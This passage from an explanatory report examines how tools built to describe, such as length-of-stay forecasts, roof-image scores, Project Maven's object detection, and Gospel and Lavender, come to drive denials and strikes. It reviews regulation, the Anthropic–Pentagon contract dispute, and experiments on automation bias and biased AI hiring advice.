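| Invented example | 1% | 90% | 0.9% to 99.9% |
| The complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% to 97.9% |

The true rate is probably well below the share of appeals won, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or confused, or don't know they can. A reversal doesn't always prove a mistake, since a doctor may have sent records that the insurer had not seen. All of these numbers also describe denials, not the error of a forecast, which is the gap between the predicted stay and the care the patient needed.

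An auditor can avoid the problem by checking a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for a 2022 report. Reviewers examined 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13% of such refusals were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The estimate covers all kinds of care and predates UnitedHealthcare's use of naviHealth, so it isn't an error rate for nH Predict, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about error rates.

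### From measuring roofs to dropping customers

Aerial photographs became useful to home insurers for measuring roofs. From 2008, the company EagleView sold reports of a roof's area and slope, calculated from these photographs, so that roofers and claims adjusters didn't have to climb up with a tape measure. A wrong measurement might lead a roofer to order too many shingles, and the roofer would notice the error.

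Other companies, including Cape Analytics, then trained software to describe the roofing material, overhanging trees, staining and missing shingles in the pictures, among other details. They combined these details into condition scores or ratings. Insurers use the results to set prices, choose homes for inspection and decide on *non-renewal* (refusing to offer a customer another policy when the current one ends).

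Software that measures a roof correctly may still misjudge its condition. A dark patch in an aerial image may be worn-out shingle, algae or shadow, and the image doesn't show whether water is getting in. A score can predict claims well across thousands of homes without showing whether a particular roof needs replacing.

In April 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported on Cindy Picos, a homeowner in northern California whose insurer, CSAA, dropped her because of aerial photographs of her roof. The company told her that the roof had "lived its life expectancy". Picos paid for an independent inspection, which found that it had another ten years of life, but CSAA declined to reconsider. An inspector can check things that an aerial camera can't, though an inspection paid for by the homeowner doesn't settle who was right. Picos also said that the insurer refused to let her see the photographs, and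 without them she could not check whether they showed the right house.

Insurers have a reasonable case for using the images. Worn roofs fail more often in storms, and the cost of repairing them raises premiums for everyone. Sending an inspector to every insured home each year would be slow and expensive, while photographs let a company check them all by the same standard. Photographs can also help owners of old but well-kept roofs, which an insurer might otherwise judge by age alone. These are strong arguments for using a score to choose which homes to inspect, but weaker ones for ending a policy without an inspection, because one visit costs little compared with what a family may lose if it can't find affordable cover elsewhere.

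Regulators have mostly applied general rules to insurers' use of these tools. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, made up of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI that many states have since issued. Under it, insurers are responsible for decisions that AI makes or supports, even when another company supplies the software, and should keep a written programme for testing and oversight. The bulletin doesn't require anyone to visit a house before an insurer drops its owner. In 2024 Pennsylvania's insurance department gave a more specific warning, telling insurers not to end policies over purely cosmetic marks in aerial images, such as streaks or discolouration.

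### What the law requires of a human reviewer

Health insurers face stricter rules. A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review a case before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. Federal regulations in force since January 2024 also require the insurer to consider the patient's own medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

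The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applied these rules to length-of-stay forecasts in February 2024 guidance. An insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify for the care. It must then give at least two days' notice, and the patient can make a fast appeal to an independent reviewer. CMS later proposed further AI-specific safeguards but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

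Several states have passed laws of their own:

- **California**, since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.
- **Texas**, since September 2025, forbids the use of an automated system to make such a denial, "wholly or partly".
- **Arizona**, since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

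These laws would restrict an insurer that used a forecast as a cut-off, but they generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. They also don't cover home insurance, so a homeowner with a badly scored roof has no comparable right to a decision by a qualified person.

The evidence on whether human review prevents mistakes is discouraging. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims in which the test didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the system helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures. Medicare also already required a health professional to review the denials in the inspector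 general's 2019 sample. Both cases predate the newer rules, which may work better.

A signature can satisfy, on paper, a rule that requires a physician's decision. Automation bias, heavy caseloads and targets all make a reviewer less likely to disagree with the software. How long medical directors spend on each case, and how often they approve more days after a coordinator refers a patient to them, would be better evidence of physician review than a signature. UnitedHealth may have records of both. If its directors almost never grant the extra days, either the coordinators are choosing cases very well or the physicians' review is adding very little. An independent check of a random sample of cases could show which.

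## How did military image analysis come to recommend strike options?

The US military founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Software that grew out of it now lets an officer select a detected object on a screen, compare the aircraft that could hit it and order the strike. The Pentagon planned part of this expansion from the start and has demonstrated much of the rest in public, so this change is better documented than similar changes in policing or insurance. The results are harder to check because the military keeps secret which strikes the software contributed to.

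### What Maven first did

American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. On April 26, 2017, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to automate some of the viewing for the campaign against Islamic State. In its founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), he asked first for "object detection, classification, and alerts". All three are perception tasks, since even an alert shows an analyst where to look without proposing a response.

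In his memo, Work also told the team to bring similar technology into "other defense intelligence mission areas" once it had succeeded with drone video. He mentioned better military decision-making as a benefit, but did not mention choosing weapons or proposing strikes.

Later that year, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the team, spoke at a conference covered by the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, chosen especially for the fight against Islamic State. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon".

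The first version of Project Maven's software reached the Middle East in December 2017 and analyzed video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, after a week, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. That figure could be the share of objects the software found or the share of its labels that were correct. The difference matters because a detector that finds 80% of vehicles may also label many rocks as vehicles.

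The journalist Katrina Manson gives much lower figures in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book based on interviews with people who worked on the project. The first models' accuracy was below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises reporting on the book. Both sets of figures could be right, because a model can do well on the landscape it was trained on and badly on a new one. A model's accuracy in one theatre of war is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

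The team soon paired the detector with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that works out an object's coordinates and shows them on a map. Coordinates are still a description, but they are also needed for an attack.

### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

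A farm worker named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only seven years later, in Manson's book.

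If Barakat's account is true, the software still correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of object detection would score this as a success. The commander had to judge separately, during a raid, whether the people inside were a threat. Nothing public shows what other information the commander had. Jason Vernau's wrongful arrest in Miami likewise followed a correct face match.

### From a yellow box to a ranked list

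Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analytics firm, replaced it and became the main contractor for Maven Smart System, the platform that now combines Maven's detections with other intelligence. The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In outline, an officer can use the platform to go from an image to an attack in five steps.

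1. **Detect.** Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each.
2. **Combine.** The platform places the detections on a map with information from other sources. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
3. **Validate.** A human checks the label that the software attached.
4. **Match.** The user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the *assets*, such as aircraft, that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
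5. **Strike.** The user orders the attack and watches its effects through the same interface.

The fourth step makes the platform a decision recommender because its output now ranks actions against a target. It ranks only ways to carry out a strike, on the assumption that the strike should happen. Public demonstrations give time, distance and fuel as example criteria, and none of these shows whether the building in the yellow box is a weapons store or a bakery. If the label is wrong, even a perfect ranking would recommend the best-placed aircraft for a strike on a bakery. The working system may use other criteria, such as the expected harm to people nearby.

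Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the change in March 2026 as going "from identifying a target to now coming up with a course of action" and then acting on it, in one system. Staff had previously needed eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. That was slow, and copying coordinates by hand introduces errors. But each handover may have given someone a chance to notice that a target looked wrong.

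Language models can help recommend more than which aircraft to use. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's mapping and imagery agency, told Manson that the models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They could also look for patterns across thousands of detections. A suggested course of action is much harder to test than a label, because nobody can check it against the picture.

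The evidence for these steps varies a lot in quality, as the table shows.

| Date | Function | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Detecting and classifying objects in drone video, as a plan | Founding memo |
| December 2017 | The same in the field, then paired with a mapping tool | Trade press |
| 2023 | A language model proposes courses of action | Palantir demonstration of planned features |
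| 2024 | One map fed by 179 data sources | Manson's book |
| November 2024 | Palantir announces a partnership to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks | Company announcement |
| By March 2026 | Choosing and ordering a strike in one system | Pentagon demonstrations and Stanley's talk |
| March 2026 | A language-model agent takes drone detections and recommends next steps | Palantir blog post |

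CSIS also relied on unpublished Palantir documents, which list "target management" and generative AI among the platform's basic functions. Demonstrations and company documents are good evidence that a feature exists or that the company wants to sell it, but they don't show how often officers use it, how often they reject its suggestions, or how it behaves when the data are bad. The public record doesn't show when the asset-ranking algorithm first went into use.

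By May 2025 the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the platform would become a *program of record*, a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Work's first aim in 2017 had been to relieve tired video analysts, but Feinberg wanted "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of the department's strategy for connecting its forces.

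### What the speed figures measure

Two numbers appear often in accounts of the Smart System. One comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The other comes from the war in Iran, where CSIS reports that the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, though it gives no source for the figure.

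These numbers measure output and labour, not how many targets were wrong. A cell of 20 people could match the old cell's speed while choosing targets better, worse or equally well. An exercise would be a good way to test this, because the organisers know what every object is and could publish how many of the chosen targets were correct. The result would still need careful interpretation, because the organisers also decide how many decoys and civilians to include.

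Higher speed makes the error rate more important, because a faster system can be more accurate per strike and still hit more wrong places. Suppose that 2% of the targets a military approves are mistakes. At 100 strikes a day, that is two wrong strikes. At 1,000 a day it is 20, and the error rate would have to fall to 0.2% to get back to two.

Speed also limits how carefully people can check each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a cell of 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes of staff time per target for all their work, including reading the intelligence and looking for civilians. The real figure for Iran could be far higher, because the number of people involved isn't public and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war began.

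CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no measurement of judgement quality to support this. Cukor has said that before such tools, his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. The claim could be true if a commander used the saved hours to examine each target more closely, but the commander could also use them to strike more targets with fewer people, which is the choice both famous figures reflect.

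Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who approves a target every minute or two has formal authority over each strike but may have little time to find a reason to refuse.

### Did AI make strikes in Somalia more harmful?

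Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars and The Intercept published together on November 18, 2026, is a rare attempt to compare civilian harm before and after the military adopted Maven. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, mostly against the insurgent group al-Shabaab, and Shabibi compared its records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. The first three rows below give the results as Bot Mutiny summarised them, and the last row is derived from them.

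| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. About nine of the earlier strikes and at least 31 of the later ones had reported civilian casualties, and with numbers this small, the difference in deaths per strike could easily be due to chance.

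A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effects from those of other changes at about the same time, including looser rules for strikes. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically". Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without AI.

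The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules, which makes the comparison even harder. Comparing only those nine months with the following two years would hold the rules roughly constant but leave fewer strikes to compare.

The biggest gap is that nobody outside the government knows which strikes used Maven, and the number is classified. Some of the 153 later strikes may not have used the software, and in others it may only have confirmed what an analyst had already seen. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role across a large sample of cases. The increase in strikes does fit Maven's aims, which included finding more targets and attacking them faster. The software could therefore have contributed to civilian deaths by making more strikes possible,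 even if it never mislabeled anyone.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars gives minimum and maximum figures because local reports conflict. Its earlier tally, covering 13 years from 2007, had a minimum of 71 civilian deaths from all US actions in Somalia. The new study has a minimum of 104 for just four of those years. Airwars has presumably found or reclassified cases since then, which is normal for this kind of research, so the figures may change again.

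### Claims of greater precision

Officials and contractors say the technology protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that it was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". This is plausible, because software that monitors every feed might detect a family entering a building after a tired analyst has looked away, and a shared map can show a planner where civilians live.

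Shabibi concludes in The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair description of the public record, but a weaker claim than the headline might suggest. The record also doesn't show that Maven made targeting less accurate.

The US military's own statements about civilian deaths in Somalia have not been reliable. US Africa Command, which runs the strikes there, once maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The same day, Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. The command later admitted that an April 2018 strike had killed two civilians, after first saying it had killed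 none, according to The Intercept (2019).

Outsiders now have even less information about strikes. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, reports that Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes there this year, but in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm. A contractor could support a claim of greater precision with three facts about each strike, all of which the military may have: whether Maven contributed, what the officers believed they were hitting, and what an investigation later found.

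Even with full records, it may soon be impossible to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could cover anything from showing a map to ranking the aircraft. But if nearly every strike involves Maven in some way, researchers have no similar group without it.

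### Are Gospel and Lavender lists of targets?

Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) deals mainly with buildings and other structures, and Lavender deals with people. The dispute over them is about whether they describe or recommend.

The disagreement about Gospel is fairly narrow. In November 2023 the Israeli military described it on its website as a system that produces a recommendation for a human intelligence researcher, with the aim that the recommendation completely match the researcher's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, told the Israeli outlet Ynet that officers used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. That is an *action rate*, the share of outputs followed by the consequential action, of about 50%. The military may have lacked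 aircraft to attack the other half or saved some targets for later, so the rate doesn't show that humans rejected them as mistaken.

Lavender is much more contested. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. His report was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. The total depended on the threshold, and a broader definition of a Hamas operative added police officers and civil defence workers.

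The officers told Abraham that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list. After that, some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly, and this check would have missed most of the men among them.

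The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its information systems were "merely tools for analysts", who had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

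The two sides could be describing the same software. A database that cross-references phone records and group memberships is a perception tool when analysts use it to start an investigation. If it ranks people by score, and officers bomb those above a cut-off after a 20-second check, it recommends decisions, whatever the military calls it. The dispute is therefore largely about what officers did after a name appeared. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the military has not published records of how long analysts spent on each name or how many they rejected. The sources' account carries considerable weight because it is specific and comes from several people, but it can't show how common 20-second checks were across the whole war.

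### Can a planned expansion be function creep?

Maven's growth fits only part of Koops's definition of function creep. The change was transformative, since ranking aircraft for a strike is a different kind of activity from finding trucks in a video. It is less clear that the change was imperceptible, because Work foresaw wider use in his memo, Pentagon officials demonstrated the new features in public, and Feinberg made the platform permanent in a written order.

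However, Work foresaw an expansion into other intelligence areas, whereas choosing which aircraft should attack is part of operations. An officer who agreed in 2017 that software should analyze drone video had not agreed that it should help make that choice. Cukor's remark that AI would not select targets "any time soon" suggests that people on the project had thought about a larger role, but he was also telling the public that such a role was far off. Maven contributed to the attack near Barisha about two years later.

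The change was also more visible to some people than to others. Senior officials could follow each step, and by 2018 Google's employees knew enough to object. Syrians and Somalis under the drones had no way of knowing, and Americans did not learn of the software's part in the Barisha attack until 2026. As with the prescription databases, officials may have authorised each step without anyone debating the result as a whole.

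The term "scope drift" can be used without settling whether anyone intended the change. The published tests of 2017 measured how well software labeled people, vehicles and buildings. Officers now use those labels in a system that ranks strike options, where a mistake has far graver consequences. The Pentagon may have tested the newer functions in secret, and its approval of a budget doesn't show whether it did. If it didn't test them, the gap between tested and actual use is large, even though the expansion was deliberate.

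### Does American policy on autonomous weapons apply?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

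Maven Smart System doesn't meet the definition as long as a human selects the target and orders the strike. It comes closer to the directive's description of *semi-autonomous* weapons, which the directive also covers. These engage only targets that an operator has selected, but they may find and identify potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them and help to prioritise them. Maven performs several of these functions. But the directive regulates weapon systems, and the most natural reading is that a software platform isn't one if it passes information to a person who then sends an aircraft. A lawyer could argue that the platform and the aircraft together form one weapon system, and the directive doesn't clearly settle the point. Even if the argument succeeded, the extra senior review would generally not apply, because a human still selects each target.

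International negotiators have made a similar distinction. In November 2026, countries at a United Nations conference on conventional weapons were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the treaty would not cover target identification systems such as Maven, because the UN defines an autonomous weapon as a single system that both selects a target and strikes it.

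The law of armed conflict still applies to every strike made with decision support, and commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. The gap is in the rules for the software itself. A missile that picks its own target triggers a special review, while a platform that suggests a thousand targets to hurried officers may not, although the platform could easily contribute to more deaths. The rules treat them differently because a human who approves each strike can prevent mistakes and answer for them. Whether people in that position catch the errors depends on automation bias and working conditions, so a definition can't settle it.

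### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute has raised the question of who may limit a system's use. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Its model Claude had powered the Smart System's language functions on classified networks. According to press reports that CSIS cites, the military used Claude through the Smart System in the Iran war.

When the two sides renegotiated in 2026, the Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. It also wanted to drop terms it had previously accepted that restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which required defense contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using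 Claude within six months. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a commander can't easily plan around software whose supplier has added its own restrictions. Anthropic can reply that the law has few specific rules for these uses, and that a developer is entitled to refuse work it thinks its product is unfit for.

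Anthropic's terms were also much narrower than the public argument might suggest. They restricted *fully* autonomous weapons, so an officer could still use Claude to analyse detections or suggest courses of action, provided that a human made the decision. Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction between decision support and weapons that act without human approval.

When a contract allows "any lawful use" of a model, officers can move it from summarising documents to proposing strikes without breaching the agreement, and nobody has to decide whether earlier tests cover the new task. If the contract listed the permitted uses instead, an auditor could check for this scope drift by comparing actual use with the list.

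The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration a security risk covered by the law (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

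On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear it by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court decides, the September ruling leaves one of the two designations in force.

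SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which, if any, would be available in the Smart System. Palantir says its software can work with many models. An officer might therefore see the same screen and the same kind of suggestion after a change of model, but new evidence would have to be gathered on how good those suggestions are.

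## Why do people act on an output that was meant only to inform them?

In Dillon's case a police officer allegedly treated a lead as an identification, and former patients say that nH Predict's planning estimate determined the day their cover ended. Neither change in use would have required new software. People's judgement, the layout of a screen, and the rewards and penalties at work can all lead people to treat a description as an instruction. Experiments have separated some of these causes.

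### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A railway guard makes an error of *commission* by acting on a wrong output, such as searching an innocent passenger because of a red outline on the screen. The guard makes an error of *omission* by missing a theft in plain view because nobody on the screen has an outline.

Checking a tool's output takes effort, and when the tool is nearly always right, checking seldom finds a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors from relying too much on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a tool can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Rare errors are hard to spot even without a machine. In an experiment described in *Automated face recognition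 assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), participants looked for pairs of photographs that showed two different people. They missed about 25% of these mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested what happens when people see an answer before forming their own. They gave 376 volunteers twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels contained no useful information.

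| Label beside the faces | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with and without labels, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match, much like changing the threshold in a piece of software. The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a human, so part of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to any earlier answer, including a colleague's.

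The effect was modest, a difference of eight percentage points between the two labels, and the participants were amateurs with nothing at stake. But the change in label raised an innocent person's chance of a false match by about half.

### Ranked lists and percentages

The order of a list can affect even professionals. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe an experiment in which researchers searched a fingerprint database, shuffled the results and gave them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

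A list can also hide alternatives. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts two commanders. One sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the system's choice. The other sees only the options the software has left, and may not realise there was a choice to make, much like a recruiter who never opens the application ranked 51st. Telling this second commander or the recruiter to think more carefully won't help if the alternatives aren't on the screen.

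Percentages have a less straightforward effect, because they can change how similar faces look without changing whom people accuse. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to compare a robber's face with those of three candidates, all presumably innocent. They had randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the highest-scoring candidate's likeness to the robber at an average of 4.21 on a seven-point scale, the middle one's at 3.58 and the lowest's at 3.20. But when they had to say who the robber was, they chose the three about equally often.

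In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with random biographical details. A candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes received 51% of the accusations, about twice as many as either of the others. Words may be more persuasive than numbers, but race could also explain the difference between the tasks, because the faces were all white in one and all black in the other.

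These participants could study the faces for as long as they liked. An officer who hears "93% match" from a colleague may give the number more weight, but this experiment didn't test that. More worryingly, about three-quarters of participants accused somebody in the task with scores, although they could answer "none of them". People seem to assume that a list of candidates includes the right person.

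### Time, targets and blame

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They reversed their first judgment in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second trials.

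People relied on the system more when rushed, which was reasonable because their own answers were worse. But when the system was wrong, its advice made them less accurate at every speed. Accuracy on those trials fell by 44% of its initial level at two seconds and by 31% at ten. The difference between these two drops could be chance, because the system made only two errors at each speed.

Doubt had a clearer effect. When the system was wrong, participants who had been guessing switched to its answer in 33% of trials, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, likewise found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks made faces harder to compare.

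Staff who have no bias towards machines may still follow an output because their employer expects them to. If managers punish people for departing from a forecast, staff may agree with it to avoid punishment, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they believe. Experimenters have paid less attention to this pressure than to individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures could instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In the case of Lavender, they think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Their account conflicts with what Israeli officers told Yuval Abraham. If it is right, retraining individual operators could not fix the problem.

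The risk of blame can also give a reviewer reason to follow an output. Suppose a reviewer expects an amount of blame *A* for overriding a correct output and *B* for following a wrong one, and thinks the output has a probability *p* of being wrong. The expected blame is (1 − *p*)*A* for overriding and *pB* for following, so overriding is safer for the reviewer only if *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). If *A* and *B* are equal, overriding is safer whenever the output is more likely to be wrong than right. If *A* is nine times *B*, overriding is safer only when the output is more than 90% likely to be wrong. Training about automation bias would not change this calculation.

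The evidence on how people assign blame is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Letting an automatic rejection stand can feel like inaction, so this tendency would make people more likely to accept it. Approving an air strike is an action even if software recommended it, so the same tendency might make an officer more cautious.

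### Choosing job candidates with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest experiments on biased recommendations, at the University of Washington. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were men with similar qualifications. Two of them were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the scenario. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded trials in which participants chose him.

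Participants completed one scenario without AI advice and three with it. The researchers simulated the advice, but based the "moderate" bias on how often three real language models had favoured white candidates. Participants had to leave out one of the four qualified men, so each set of choices included either both white candidates or both of the others. These are the results for high-status jobs:

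| AI advice | Scenarios in which people chose both white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 75% |
| Moderately against them | 25% |
| Recommending only white candidates | 90% |
| Recommending only the others | 9% |

When the simulated AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its advice almost exactly. It favoured white candidates about 74% of the time when biased towards them and 26% when biased against them. Even participants who considered the advice poor were affected. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when they had no advice.

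The experiment's design made the advice easy to follow. The four candidates were about equally good, so in any one scenario a participant could use the recommendation to break the tie without making an obvious mistake. Over many scenarios, however, the group's choices reproduced the bias. The experiment doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on a machine's advice. But large applicant pools contain many near-ties, and those are the cases where recruiters are supposed to exercise judgement.

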